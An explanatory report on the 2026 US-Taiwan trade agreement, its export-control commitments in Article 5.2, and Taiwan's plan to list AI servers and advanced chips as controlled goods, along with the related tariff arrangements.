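# The US-Taiwan trade deal and Taiwan's planned export controls on AI chips and servers

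## Background: Taiwan's AI hardware, export controls and the two 2026 agreements

In mid-October 2026 Taiwan's economy minister, Kung Ming-hsin, told Bloomberg that Taiwan would add AI servers and advanced chips to its controlled-goods list, which covers products that require an export permit. According to Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan targets illicit AI server exports to China with five-year prison terms*, Kung expects some of the new measures to match American ones "because we have made quite some commitments in the Agreement on Reciprocal Trade", which Taiwan and the United States signed in February 2026. Kung did not say when the measures would start.

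Taiwan, which exports heavily to the United States, wanted lower tariffs, and in return Washington wanted, among other things, help in keeping AI chips away from China. Most of those chips are made in Taiwan, where American customs officers have no powers. As of October, according to Nieuws.nl's *Taiwan beperkt export AI-chips naar China* (2026), Taiwan did not treat the unauthorised export of AI chips to China as a crime. US officials have alleged that Nvidia hardware worth billions of dollars reached China in recent years despite American restrictions.

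The plan could have come from Taiwan's promise to Washington in the trade agreement, but a run of smuggling cases at home could also have produced much the same policy. Kung told legislators on 17 June, four months before the interview, that the ministry had already begun amending the relevant laws. According to TechNews' *AI 晶片輸中管制加嚴，經長：已著手修法會盡快處理* (2026), he was responding to a smuggling case. Legislators wanted tighter controls because of suspicions that Super Micro, an American server maker, had a part in moving Nvidia chips illegally to China.

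### Taiwan's place in AI hardware

An AI chip is a processor that carries out very large numbers of calculations in parallel, as training and running AI models requires. Nvidia, a Californian company, designs the best-known AI chips, and Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes them. Free Malaysia Today's *Taiwan aims to be strategic AI partner in US tariff deal* (2026) calls TSMC the world's main producer of advanced AI chips. Taiwan has the "vast majority" of the world's AI chip manufacturing, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan eyes curbs on AI chip sales to China* (2026).

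Other companies assemble finished chips into AI servers, machines that combine several chips with memory, networking and cooling. Data centres install these servers by the thousand. Taiwanese firms dominate this stage too. A 2026 report by the news service 商傳媒 (Sun Media), *臺灣研擬收緊先進晶片出口管制 伺服器供應鏈啟動合規評估*, lists Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron among the contract manufacturers. Gigabyte and Asus also build servers around Nvidia processors.

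Servers pass through many more hands than chips, which makes their final destination easier to hide. TSMC is one company, and its customers are mostly large chip designers it knows well. Server assemblers sell to brands, brands sell to distributors, and distributors sell to data centres in dozens of countries. PBS NewsHour's *Taiwan charges 9 over illegal AI server exports to China* (2026) reports that the nine people Taiwanese prosecutors charged in August 2026 are accused of exporting servers to China, not loose chips. A control that covered only chips would miss much of the problem, which is presumably why Kung named both chips and servers.

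Taiwan's economy depends heavily on this business. 商傳媒 reports that chips and components for information and communications products still make up more than 80% of Taiwan's exports to China, even as its exports overall shift towards the United States. That figure includes ordinary chips of every kind, so it does not measure what a control on AI hardware would cost. Gigabyte is a better indication. It gets 20% to 25% of its server business from Southeast Asia and has held back some orders there while it waits for export permits.

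On 4 December 2026, Nvidia disclosed that it was re-evaluating some shipments of controlled products in Taiwan. It also said it would delay its quarterly report while its board investigated possible breaches of export rules and other matters. Taiwan's main stock index fell 5.1% on the next trading day (Stan, 2026, *Taiwan says it is working with the US to stop AI servers*).

### How an export control works

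Most export controls have the same four parts: a list of goods, a list of destinations or buyers, a permit and a penalty.

The list of goods usually defines what the rule covers by technical specification, because a product name is easy to change. For AI chips the natural measure is processing power, and one of the people who described Taiwan's deliberations to Bloomberg in June expected a threshold of that kind, much like the American one. A high threshold would exempt slightly slower chips, but a low one could mean that even gaming computers need permits.

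The second part determines which sales of those goods need approval. A government can require approval for sales to a whole country, as Taiwan did in September 2025. Its trade regulator began requiring advance approval for most chips sold to South Africa, whose government wanted Taiwan's representative office downgraded and moved out of the capital. Taiwan backed down two days later. Bloomberg's *Taiwan Curbs Chip Exports to South Africa in Rare Power Move* (2025) describes the requirement as the first time Taiwan had used its chip industry as a weapon in this way.

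A government can also name particular buyers, as the US Commerce Department does with its Entity List. Taiwan keeps a similar list, to which it added two of China's most important technology companies, Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC, in June 2025. TechNews' *台灣強化高科技貨品出口管制，經濟部積極回應並更新實體清單* (2026) reported that the economy ministry published a further update on 9 June 2026. Lists of buyers spare most legitimate trade, but a listed company can order through an unlisted one, and registering a new company can take only an afternoon. A rule for a whole country prevents this within that country, but diversion remains possible, where goods go to an innocent-looking buyer in a third country and then on to the forbidden one.

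Permits let officials review a sale before it happens. The exporter declares what it is shipping, to whom and for what use, and the authority approves the sale, refuses it or attaches conditions. Many governments add a catch-all control, which requires a permit even for unlisted goods if the exporter knows or suspects that the use or user is prohibited. Catch-all rules are broad but hard to enforce, because a prosecutor must show what the exporter knew.

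Once Taiwan lists AI servers and chips, shipping them without a permit would become an offence under the Foreign Trade Act, with a maximum sentence of five years in prison. Until then, Taiwanese officials can warn a seller that a shipment may break American rules, but prosecutors must find some other Taiwanese law that the seller has broken. When the authorities made their first known detentions of alleged AI chip smugglers, in May 2026, the charge was falsifying documents. According to the Straits Times, this can be harder to prove. A smuggler who filled in the forms truthfully would, on the face of it, not have committed that offence.

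### Why American rules reach Taiwanese factories

The United States first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in 2022, to prevent Beijing from using Nvidia's processors to gain a military advantage. Companies may still sell the controlled chips there if the Commerce Department grants a licence.

An ordinary export control applies when goods leave the country that made the rule, but an Nvidia chip may never enter the United States. TSMC makes it in Taiwan, a Taiwanese company builds it into a server, and the server leaves from a Taiwanese port. The United States therefore uses the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which applies American export controls to foreign-made goods that meet two conditions. The goods must be the direct product of certain US technology or software, or of a plant that depends on such technology, and they must be going to a destination or buyer that the rule covers.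 Advanced chips easily meet the first condition because their designers use American software and TSMC's production lines contain American machines.

An AI server shipped from Taiwan to Shanghai already needs an American licence, but Washington cannot directly enforce that requirement in Taiwan. It can fine companies that do business in the United States, prosecute people within its reach, and put a foreign firm on the Entity List, which cuts it off from American technology. Those threats matter a great deal to TSMC or Foxconn, but much less to a small trading company that has no American business and may not exist next year. American agents cannot search that company's warehouse, and a Taiwanese judge applies Taiwanese law. If Taiwan created a matching offence, its own customs officers and prosecutors could act.

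Taiwan's economy ministry plans to align the country's regulations with the US Foreign Direct Product Rule under the trade agreement, according to *Taiwan eyes US FDPR alignment to block AI transshipment* (Chuang, 2026). Alignment can hardly mean copying the rule, which exists to reach goods made outside the United States. For servers leaving its own ports, Taiwan would need only an ordinary permit requirement. It is harder to say whether Taiwan would cover the same chips and buyers as the American rule.

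The United States has kept changing those categories. Around the start of June 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, made clear that sales to Chinese companies' subsidiaries in third countries such as Malaysia also require a licence. Two senators, one from each party, then asked for further rules to stop contract manufacturers such as TSMC from making advanced AI chips for those subsidiaries, according to Taipei Times' *Senators urge US government to close chip loophole* (2026).

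In November the department tightened its rules again. Since 19 November, Stan writes, exports of certain advanced chips to several countries, including Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, have needed a licence. 商傳媒 describes a November measure, possibly the same one, as a draft that takes into account where a chip's designer is located and would require manufacturers to get a licence before exporting. A government that promises to match American controls will have to change its own whenever the American ones change, unless the promise specifies a date or version.

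### The two agreements of 2026

The United States has had no diplomatic relations with Taiwan since 1979, when it recognised the government in Beijing. The two governments deal with each other through bodies that are formally unofficial. The American Institute in Taiwan (AIT) does the work of a US embassy, and the Taipei Economic and Cultural Representative Office (TECRO) does the same for Taiwan in Washington. The February signing followed this convention. Taiwan's representative in Washington, Alexander Yui, and an AIT managing director, Ingrid Larson, signed the agreement while the US Trade Representative, the US Commerce Secretary and Taiwan's vice premier presided, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan signs trade deal with U.S. to cut tariffs, open markets* (2026). The American announcement, USTR's *Ambassador Greer Oversees Signing of U.S.-Taiwan Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* (2026),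 describes the signing as "under the auspices" of the two bodies.

News reports have used "trade deal" for two documents. The memorandum that the two sides signed on 15 January 2026 covers Taiwanese investment in the United States and US tariffs on Taiwanese chips. The trade agreement of 12 February 2026 covers tariffs and market access for goods more widely, and contains the export control commitments that Kung cited in October.

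Washington's main purpose in January was to move production to the United States. The US Commerce Department announced that Taiwan would provide at least $250 billion in credit guarantees to help its companies invest in the United States, where the two sides would also set up industrial parks. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the aim was to bring 40% of Taiwan's chip supply chain and production to the United States, and that tariffs would probably have been 100% if Taipei had refused, DW reported. Speaking to reporters in Taiwan, Kung instead emphasized that, on current plans, Taiwan would remain the world's most important producer of AI semiconductors, Firstpost reported.

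If Kung is right, controls on exports from Taiwan will matter for years, however many factories are built in Arizona or elsewhere. The February signing did not settle what those controls would be. In June the economy ministry said it was still consulting Washington on whether to place advanced chips under export controls, and one person familiar with the talks told Bloomberg that Taipei had agreed to follow the American approach broadly but had not decided how far to go. By 6 December the ministry was "reviewing supporting measures" for an expansion of the controls, as quoted in Hürriyet Daily News' *Taiwan reviews chip export controls after Nvidia scandal*, but gave no details.

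### Timeline

- **June 2025:** Taiwan adds Huawei and SMIC to its list of restricted buyers.
- **23 September 2025:** Taiwan announces curbs on chip sales to South Africa, which it drops two days later.
- **15 January 2026:** Taiwan and the United States sign the January memorandum on investment and chip tariffs.
- **12 February 2026:** AIT and TECRO sign the trade agreement in Washington.
- **May 2026:** Taiwanese authorities make their first known detentions of alleged AI chip smugglers.
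- **9 June 2026:** The economy ministry responds to reports of planned AI chip controls and updates its list of buyers.
- **17 June 2026:** Kung tells legislators that the ministry has begun amending the relevant laws.
- **24 August 2026:** Prosecutors charge nine people, including Nvidia and Super Micro staff, over server exports to China.
- **16 October 2026:** Bloomberg publishes Kung's plan to list AI servers and advanced chips.
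- **19 November 2026:** A US licence requirement takes effect for certain advanced chips going to parts of Southeast Asia.
- **6 December 2026:** The economy ministry confirms joint work with US authorities on diversion cases and a review of wider controls.

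## What the trade agreement requires on export controls

Nearly all the commitments that Kung cited in October are in Article 5.2 of the trade agreement, where six of the ten paragraphs deal with export controls or sanctions. USTR linked to the full text when it announced the signing. Its public summary, *Fact Sheet on U.S.-Taiwan Agreement on Reciprocal Trade*, covers details such as ketchup, bison meat and the names of cheeses, but the item on economic security mentions only government procurement, not export controls.

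AIT and TECRO signed the agreement for the two governments, so its clauses place the duties on those bodies. In practice, "TECRO, through its Designated Representative, shall" means "Taiwan's government must".

### The six duties

Article 5.2(1) requires Taiwan to maintain "an effective and robust export control regime" and to cooperate more closely with American authorities, partly through the existing multilateral regimes, in which governments agree on common lists of goods to control. Taiwan must also align with the American controls in force and ensure that nobody undermines them or backfills by supplying the goods they restrict.

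Backfilling happens when one country stops its companies from selling something and a competitor in another country makes the sale instead. Suppose the United States bars an American firm from selling a chipmaking tool to a Chinese factory, and the factory buys a similar machine from a Taiwanese toolmaker. If that machine does not rely on any American technology, the Foreign Direct Product Rule does not apply, and only a Taiwanese permit requirement could stop the sale.

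Taiwan already has such a requirement for some tools. Its controls on exports to China cover 12 categories of wafer-making equipment, according to *立院公聽會討修貿易法 防堵高階晶片輸出中國* (2026), a report by Taiwan's public broadcaster, PTS, on a legislative hearing of 2 November. To prevent backfilling more generally, officials would have to compare that list with the American one and add what is missing.

Article 5.2(2) is more concrete and requires Taiwan to issue additional rules to prevent the diversion of advanced semiconductors and related equipment, machine tools, "advanced computing items" and other critical technologies to covered nations. It uses the definition of those nations in a US statute on what the Pentagon may buy and sell. The requirement also applies well beyond AI. For example, Taiwan makes machine tools, and the rules must prevent their diversion to Russia, which is a covered nation.

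The word "additional" means that Taiwan cannot comply just by keeping the controls it already had. In *The Security Architecture of the Taiwan-US Trade Deal*, Lin (2026), a law professor at Taiwan's National Tsing Hua University, interprets the clause as also requiring Taiwan to block the indirect routes through which controlled technology reaches China from third countries.

Taiwanese law had a large gap here. Taiwan lists China as a restricted destination under Article 13 of the Foreign Trade Act, but the restriction applied only to wafer-making equipment, not to chips or the key materials for wafers. Legislators have proposed a new Article 13-2 that would add certain chips, materials and components, along with a clause against shipping them through third places.

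Lin told the hearing that the ministry could do the same thing without a new article by widening its public notice and creating a separate list of high-tech goods for China. PTS reports that some scholars preferred this route because a notice is easier to update. If existing law allows this, Taiwan had the legal power to control AI chips before it signed the trade deal.

*Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority* (2025), a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, similarly found that American allies can usually impose some controls on advanced chips that no multilateral regime covers. A lack of legal power therefore does not by itself explain why their rules differ from American ones. On this view, the agreement gave Taiwan a reason to use a power it already had.

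CSIS also found that allies often have no equivalent of the Foreign Direct Product Rule. Article 5.2(3) requires Taiwan to align its export control rules with American ones, "particularly with respect to" that rule as it applies to semiconductors and related technology. The American rule can cover a server that a Taiwanese company assembles in Mexico or Malaysia, but a permit requirement at Taiwan's ports would not.

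A true counterpart would therefore have Taiwan claim authority over goods that factories abroad make with Taiwanese technology. That would be a bold step for a government that most others do not recognise. On a narrower reading, Taiwan need only stop its own ports from being used to get around the American rule. The ministry seems to favour this reading, since Chuang says the aim is to prevent Taiwan from becoming a loophole for transshipment.

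Article 5.2(4) requires Taiwan to establish "effective enforcement mechanisms" for administrative and criminal action against both export control violations and smuggling. A ministry can impose a fine or suspend a company's trading rights on its own, but a criminal case requires a criminal offence, which listing AI chips and servers would create.

The legislators' proposal would go beyond listing by adding longer sentences, higher fines and compulsory confiscation of profits. Better enforcement also depends on officials outside the economy ministry. Kung told legislators in June that the amendments affected the national security authorities, the National Science and Technology Council and the finance ministry, and that these bodies had to confer before the government could settle the text, TechNews reported.

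Article 5.2(5) requires Taiwan to initiate the legal reforms it needs for two kinds of control on exports that a list of goods will miss. One is a catch-all control on national security grounds that goes beyond weapons of mass destruction. The wording implies that Taiwan already had a catch-all for such weapons, which would let officials stop an unlisted pump bound for a missile factory. It would not let them stop an unlisted server bound for a Chinese military laboratory, or a chip whose performance falls just under the threshold on the list.

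The other is a control on intangible technology, meaning know-how that crosses a border without a physical shipment. A company might email a chip design, give a foreign client remote access to software or send an engineer to advise, and customs officers would see none of it. Lin calls intangible technology a long-standing weakness in Taiwan's controls and expects the clause to affect technical cooperation and perhaps research collaborations.

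These reforms are probably the part of the article that depends most on the legislature. President Lai Ching-te's party is in the minority there, according to Global Taiwan Institute's *What’s In the New US-Taiwan “Agreement on Reciprocal Trade”?* (2026).

Article 5.2(6) requires Taiwan to cooperate and "regularly consult" with Washington "with a view to restricting" Taiwanese nationals' dealings with anyone on the US Entity List or either of two US Treasury lists. The first Treasury list, of Specially Designated Nationals, covers those whose assets the United States freezes and with whom Americans may not do business. The second, a consolidated list, covers people and firms under lighter sanctions.

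Taiwan enforces its own list of buyers through export permits, so officials have little control over a loan, a service contract or a sale by a Taiwanese company's foreign branch, all of which count as dealings by Taiwanese nationals. To restrict these, Taiwan would need financial or sanctions powers as well as export controls.

The paragraph does not oblige Taiwan to copy the American lists. Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan should review past U.S. export control listings* (2026) reported that in August a Taiwan-based researcher urged the government to close gaps in its own controls by reviewing the entities Washington had listed before 2022, but advised against automatically adopting every American designation. This proposal would be consistent with a duty to consult. Even before the agreement, The Diplomat's *Silicon Statecraft Alignment* (2025) described Taiwan's listing of Chinese companies in June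 2025 as a shift towards closer alignment with the United States.

### Infrastructure, research and investment

The next three paragraphs of Article 5.2 concern technology from, and partnerships with, "countries of concern", a phrase that Section 5 does not define. Taiwan must phase out existing technology from those countries and keep their new technology out of its critical digital infrastructure. That infrastructure includes mobile networks, subsea cables, cloud systems, data centres, port cranes and airport scanners. Taiwan may not host satellite ground stations for those countries' authorities or entities they control.

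Taiwan must also adopt "robust research security measures" and make no science and technology agreements with those authorities, especially in AI, biotechnology and quantum computing. Under Article 5.3, it must review inbound and outbound investment for national security risks and cooperate with Washington on investment security. Taiwan already screened investment, according to the Global Taiwan Institute, so the clause mainly adds closer coordination.

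### How firm the duties are

All six export control paragraphs use "shall", but the verbs that follow differ considerably in strength. One way to compare the paragraphs is by what Taiwan would have to do, or fail to do, to indisputably violate each one.

| Paragraph | Taiwan must | A clear breach would be |
|---|---|---|
| 5.2(1) | maintain an effective regime and strengthen cooperation | letting Taiwanese suppliers take over sales that Washington has banned |
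| 5.2(2) | issue additional measures against diversion | issuing none |
| 5.2(3) | align its rules with American ones | requiring no permit for a major class of chips that Washington controls |
| 5.2(4) | establish enforcement mechanisms | having no offence with which to charge a smuggler |
| 5.2(5) | initiate legal reforms | never drafting a bill |
| 5.2(6) | cooperate and consult regularly | refusing to meet |

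"Initiate" is a weak commitment. Taiwan's government would arguably meet it by sending a catch-all bill to the legislature, even if legislators voted it down. That may be why a government without a majority could accept the clause. "Align" is firm but vague, because two sets of rules can share a purpose while differing in their thresholds, their exemptions and the countries they cover.

None of the six paragraphs on export controls sets a deadline, so the only time pressure comes from outside the agreement. The tariff schedule, by contrast, does specify timing. Most of Taiwan's cuts apply on the day the agreement enters into force, and a few are phased in over three years. In May 2026, a US government notice stated that the agreement "has not yet entered into force", according to NTD's *US Cuts Tariffs on Select Taiwan Goods, but Chip Question Remains Open*.

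Article 5.2 also places obligations only on Taiwan. This is partly natural, because the United States already has the controls that Taiwan is to match. But the United States did not promise to consult Taiwan before changing a rule, or even to give notice of the change. Elsewhere in Section 5, the United States mostly uses the words "intends", "will take into account" or "may" for its own actions. Its one firm promise of its own is to work with Taiwan on streamlining defence trade.

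Lin acknowledges the asymmetry but sees the agreement as a shared choice. In Lin's view, the promise on diversion is less a concession than a way of recognizing a weakness that Taiwan is well placed to fix. That reasonably explains why Taiwan might want stricter controls, but not why the terms are asymmetric, since two governments with a common aim could have written a duty to consult that applied to both.

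### Whether Taiwan must follow later American changes

In *The U.S.-Taiwan ART's Export Control Puzzle*, Yee (2026) presents what "alignment" requires as a puzzle. A large part of the puzzle is which date's American rules apply, because Article 5.2(1) refers to American controls "in force", Article 5.2(3) refers simply to American rules, and neither gives a date.

The agreement requires Taiwan to match the American licence requirement of 19 November for parts of Southeast Asia only if Taiwan promised to match whatever controls are in force at a given time, rather than just those of February 2026. Taiwan would then need a similar permit requirement for Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, none of which is a covered nation.

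Two points favour reading the agreement as covering new export controls as well as existing ones. The tariff schedule uses the duties in effect on 30 January 2026 as its baseline, which shows that the drafters set a fixed date when they wanted one. And if the promise to prevent backfilling covered only old controls, it would lose much of its value within a year or two, because companies would backfill the new ones.

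Taiwan also has arguments on its side. Article 5.1 covers American restrictions on imports from third countries. Under it, Washington intends to notify Taiwan of a new measure, and Taiwan must then adopt one of "equivalent restrictive effect", in accordance with its own law. Article 5.2, on export controls, has no such procedure, though the drafters could have included one. Any amendment to the agreement also needs the written consent of both sides, and a Taiwanese lawyer could object that a promise to copy all future American rules lets Washington change Taiwan's obligations on its own.

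The requirement is still better read as covering whatever controls are in force at any given time, mainly because that is the most natural meaning of "in force". Taiwan could reasonably insist on some time to catch up when those controls change, though.

Even then, officials in Taipei may struggle to work out from the published regulations what the American rule is, since a senior member of Congress has had to ask. In January 2025 the United States adopted a rule requiring chip manufacturers to check their customers more carefully, after chips made by TSMC ended up with Huawei. On 6 August 2026 John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, was pressing the Commerce Department to clarify that this rule remained in force, Yee writes.

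Washington might also loosen its controls. The Foreign Direct Product Rule was narrow from 1959 to 2019 and has expanded greatly since. Nothing prevents the Trump administration from scaling it back, according to *Out of Control* (2026), an article in the Chicago Journal of International Law. The article warns of retaliation and damage to America's reputation if the rule stays so broad. On 2 December 2026, Rhodium Group wrote in *Recursive Self-Denial* that American technology controls could shift toward deal-making with China or tougher enforcement, with something in between most likely.

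If Washington allowed Nvidia to sell a certain chip to China again, Taiwan could probably still keep a stricter rule legally. "Align" could be read as requiring Taiwan to relax its rule too, but the rest of the article supports only strictness. A Taiwanese rule that was tougher than the American one would not backfill or undermine anything, and no clause ends the duty to prevent diversion when Washington relaxes its own rule.

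In practice, Taiwan would come under heavy pressure not to refuse a sale that the American government had approved, because TSMC makes Nvidia's chips and a refusal would block the sale. Under a permit system, Taiwan could leave the chip on its controlled-goods list and grant a permit to any exporter with an American licence. Its controls would then tighten or loosen with Washington's without Taiwan amending its own rules each time.

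### What happens if Taiwan falls short

Article 7.4 of the agreement lets a side that believes the other has broken a provision review the agreement's terms and "take action in accordance with its law". That side must first seek consultations when practicable. Section 7, on enforcement, sets up no court or arbitration panel, so each side decides for itself whether the other has broken the agreement, and the text does not limit how severe the response may be.

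The agreement lets either side raise tariffs if the other breaches it, but a dispute would hurt Taiwan much more, since Taiwan signed partly to get lower tariffs. The United States could raise tariffs if it found Taiwan's export controls too weak. If Taiwan raised tariffs over an American breach, it would put its own exporters at considerable risk.

Taiwan could face higher tariffs even if it complies with the agreement, because Article 7.4 also leaves each side free to impose further duties to remedy unfair trade practices, deal with a surge in imports or protect its security. In July 2026, the United States announced duties of this kind, under Section 301, on imports from 60 economies. Some Taiwanese goods faced a 10% duty, according to Focus Taiwan's *U.S. announces Section 301 tariffs; some Taiwan goods to face 10% duty* (2026).

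Either side may also terminate the agreement under Article 7.6 by giving six months' written notice and an opportunity for the other side to consult "when practicable". Lin calls this a standard, consensual clause, although neither side needs the other's consent to terminate.

Two other clauses give the United States a specific right to terminate the agreement and reimpose tariffs if Taiwan enters into a digital trade agreement, or a new bilateral free trade or preferential economic agreement, with a covered nation such as China. The export control obligations have no such provision, so if Taiwan's controls on AI servers were weak, the United States would have only the agreement's general remedies.

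Article 5.4(8) is probably a stronger incentive than any of these. When the United States considers Taiwan for favourable treatment, including exceptions to tariffs, it "will take into account" how Taiwan has implemented Section 5 and whether its actions are adequate. Washington alone decides what is adequate, and it can withhold such treatment without proving a breach, terminating anything or raising a tariff.

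The January memorandum also links tariff treatment to security alignment. It promises Taiwan preferential treatment in the Section 232 tariffs on semiconductors, in the USTR fact sheet's words "taking into account" Taiwan's alignment with the United States on economic and national security.

While Taiwan was drafting its controls, in November 2026, USTR proposed a Section 301 tariff of up to 15% on Taiwanese goods, with exemptions for semiconductors, computers and servers. It kept a tariff of up to 25% as an alternative. USTR plans a public hearing for January 2027, according to the Taiwanese news site 三立新聞網's guide to the exemptions, *美301調查豁免清單 台股14廠快筆記*. The products that Washington proposes to exempt overlap heavily with those it wants Taiwan to control, so Taiwanese officials could see a connection even if USTR did not intend one.

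Section 5 also contains Taiwan's promises to spend more than 3% of GDP on defence and to develop shipbuilding, and the Global Taiwan Institute expects future tariff exemptions to depend on these as well as on export controls. A government that disappointed Washington on defence might find strict chip controls a relatively easy way to make up for it, or might use defence spending to make up for weak chip controls.

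Article 5.4(9) offers Taiwan a different reward. If the United States determines that Taiwan is cooperating on shared security issues, it "may", but does not have to, take this into account when it administers its own export controls and investment reviews. A Taiwanese company could then get a licence for American technology more easily, or a quicker review when it buys an American firm.

### What the text leaves to Taiwan

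The export control clauses refer to "advanced computing items", which easily includes servers, but they do not mention AI servers, Nvidia or a performance threshold. They do not require Taiwan to add servers to its controlled-goods list, or even to use a list. They require criminal enforcement but do not set a sentence, so Taiwan chose the five-year maximum itself.

The ministry nevertheless describes its plan in terms close to the agreement's. PTS reports that the ministry said after the November hearing that it was working on additional regulatory measures, export control rules consistent with American law, and effective enforcement mechanisms. Those are the duties in Article 5.2(2), (3) and (4), in the same order. The ministry cited the authority of the Foreign Trade Act as well as its commitments to Washington.

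That resemblance is good evidence that the agreement shaped the plan, but weaker evidence that Taiwan would not have acted without it. Legislators called the hearing partly because of repeated smuggling cases. Taipei Times' *Taiwan mulls curbs on AI chip exports to China* (2026) reported that in June, people familiar with the government's thinking had already told Bloomberg that the proposed controls were meant to deal with smuggling and align Taiwan further with the United States, even at the risk of a rebuke from Beijing. At the hearing, a professor of international trade at National Chengchi University recommended technical cooperation with other governments and saw no need for an international agreement to handle it.

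## What Taiwan gets in return, and whether the agreement binds

Taiwan accepted the obligations in Article 5.2, and promised to open much of its market to American goods, mainly to get better tariff treatment. Semiconductors, computers and related products make up more than 70% of Taiwan's exports to the United States, according to a statement from the cabinet's trade team in 台灣好新聞's *美公布「結構性產能過剩」301條款調查結果* (2026). Washington promised these products favourable treatment in the January memorandum under Section 232, a law that lets the US president restrict imports on national security grounds. Traditional industrial goods and farm products make up a little over 20%, and Washington agreed to a general tariff of 15% on them.

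The chip terms therefore cover about three times as much trade as the 15% rate, although much of the political argument in Taiwan has been about the rate.

### The 15% rate

The United States charges most of its trading partners the same ordinary duty on a given product. In April 2025 President Trump announced "reciprocal" tariffs on top of those duties. Vice Premier Cheng Li-chiun, who leads Taiwan's trade team, recalled in 東森美洲電視's *美對台301關稅待定案！鄭麗君：有信心維持15％不疊加* (2026) that Taiwan's rate was first 32% and then 20% plus the ordinary duty.

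Under the tariff schedule in AIT and TECRO's *Agreement on Reciprocal Trade*, the ordinary duty counts towards the 15%. If a product's ordinary duty is below 15%, the US adds just enough to bring the total to 15%, and it adds nothing if the ordinary duty is already 15% or more.

The agreement lowers tariffs most on products with high ordinary American duties. The total duty on a machine part with an ordinary duty of 5% would fall from 25% under the earlier rate to 15% under the agreement. For a garment with an ordinary duty of 18%, the total would fall from 38% to 18%. For a product with no ordinary duty, it would fall only from 20% to 15%.

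Many goods are exempt from the reciprocal tariff and are subject only to the ordinary duty. BowerGroupAsia's *US, Taiwan Sign Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* reports 2,072 exempt product categories, 1,811 industrial and 261 agricultural. They include generic medicines, aircraft components and natural resources that the United States cannot supply for itself.

### Duty-free quotas for chips

In January 2026, Trump signed a proclamation under Section 232 on imports of semiconductors, chipmaking equipment and products derived from them. The proclamation directed the Commerce Secretary and the US Trade Representative to negotiate with trading partners over those imports, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action on Certain Advanced Computing Chips* (2026). The January memorandum covers the duties that might follow.

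Taiwanese chipmakers that build plants in the United States get relief from Section 232 duties. While a plant is under construction, its owner may import up to 2.5 times the planned capacity without paying these duties, and pays a reduced rate on anything above that. Once the plant is complete, the duty-free allowance falls to 1.5 times the new capacity. These figures come from the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Restoring American Semiconductor Manufacturing Leadership*.

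If the allowance is annual, a company building an American plant that will process 100,000 silicon wafers a year could import the chips from 250,000 wafers a year free of Section 232 duty during construction. If it shipped 300,000 wafers' worth in a year, it would pay the reduced rate on the last 50,000.

When the plant opens, the allowance drops to 150,000 wafers, but the plant supplies another 100,000. The company can still supply American customers with 250,000 wafers' worth of chips without paying the duty, but 100,000 of those wafers are now made in the United States instead of Taiwan.

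If the chips on each wafer sold for $10,000 and the full tariff were 20% (both invented figures), the allowance during construction would save the company up to $500 million a year compared with paying the full rate. A Taiwanese chipmaker with no American plant would get no such allowance, and its best hope would be to have its chips included on a list of exempt products.

The quotas do not apply today, because there is no general chip tariff for them to reduce. The trade team acknowledged in a statement published by 台灣好新聞 that the United States had not proposed one as of 26 November. Taiwan has so far obtained a promise about a future tariff, and the value of that promise depends on how high Washington sets the rate and which goods the tariff covers.

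Some details also needed further negotiation. In June, Cheng said that Taiwan had asked Washington to settle the quotas and a list of exemptions before imposing any chip tariff, and that until then, "the later the better" for a tariff, according to 中央社's *鄭麗君：美232半導體關稅定案前 擬先確認台廠優惠待遇* (2026). Kung was more confident in November, saying that the memorandum had removed the uncertainty over Section 232 for chips and information technology, according to 郭's *美公布產能過剩301調查 擬對台課稅15%不疊加MFN* (2026). His claim seems too strong while nobody outside the US government knows what the tariff will be. Servers are a particular difficulty because the quotas are for companies that make chips, so a firm that only assembles servers would depend on how Washington treats products that contain chips.

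### The Supreme Court ruling and the tariffs that followed

On 20 February 2026, eight days after the signing in Washington, the US Supreme Court ruled in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that the emergency powers law behind the reciprocal tariffs did not authorise them.

The ruling weakened the main American promise in the trade agreement. The tariff schedule defines the 15% rate by reference to the additional duty in Executive Order 14257, which created the reciprocal tariffs. The United States had therefore agreed to limit a duty it could no longer charge. The agreement does not limit duties under other laws. Even if it took effect unchanged, Taiwan would have strong political grounds to expect a 15% rate but only a weak legal claim to it.

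The Trump administration first used Section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974, which permits a temporary tariff. The tariff was 10% on top of ordinary duties for all countries until 24 July, according to 張's *美301調查出爐！對台稅率最高15%* (2026). A US court ruled against it in May, but in June Liberty Times still described the 10% rate as current and expected new duties to replace it at the end of July (*國會若否決台美協議恐遭美加稅*, 2026).

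The temporary tariff was better than the deal for Taiwanese exporters whose products had an ordinary duty below 5%. With an ordinary duty of 2%, the total under the temporary tariff was 12%, compared with 15% under the agreement. The totals were equal at an ordinary duty of 5%, and at 8% the temporary tariff brought the total to 18%, three points more than under the agreement.

Meanwhile, before Taiwan's legislature had approved either document, the United States began carrying out parts of the deal that did not depend on the emergency powers law. At the end of May it announced Section 232 concessions for goods other than chips and backdated them to 1 May, according to PTS' summary page *台美關稅* (2026). These capped the duty on Taiwanese car parts at 15% and removed Section 232 duties from certain products made with steel and aluminium. The 28 May notice relied on Section 232 and a September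 2025 executive order, NTD reported.

To replace the general tariff with something longer-lasting, the administration turned to Section 301, under which USTR conducted two sets of investigations. The first set concerned imports made with forced labour and led to the duties of 24 July. Taiwan's rate was 10%, this time including the ordinary duty, compared with 12.5% for Japan and South Korea. The United States also exempted 2,231 Taiwanese products. Taiwan News, citing Bloomberg, described the investigation as part of a wider effort to revive Trump's tariff agenda.

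Cheng immediately warned that the 10% rate was not final, because USTR had not finished its other set of investigations (Focus Taiwan, *Taiwan's Section 301 tariff rate not final*, 2026). USTR had opened these in March to examine whether certain economies had more manufacturing capacity than the market justified (*Initiation of Section 301 Investigations*, 2026). On 25 November, USTR (2026) found against Taiwan and the other 13 economies on which it reached a decision.

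USTR's proposed 15% cap for Taiwan would include both the ordinary duty and the forced-labour duty. Japan, South Korea, Switzerland and the European Union would have the same cap. On top of ordinary duties, China and Singapore would pay 20% and Vietnam up to 35%, 郭 reported. The new duties would take effect only after a public hearing that opens on 25 January 2027, according to Reuters' *US proposes tariffs over excess production* (2026).

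The table below shows the general tariff rate at each stage. It leaves out exempt goods and anything under Section 232, so it does not show the tariff on most of Taiwan's chips and servers.
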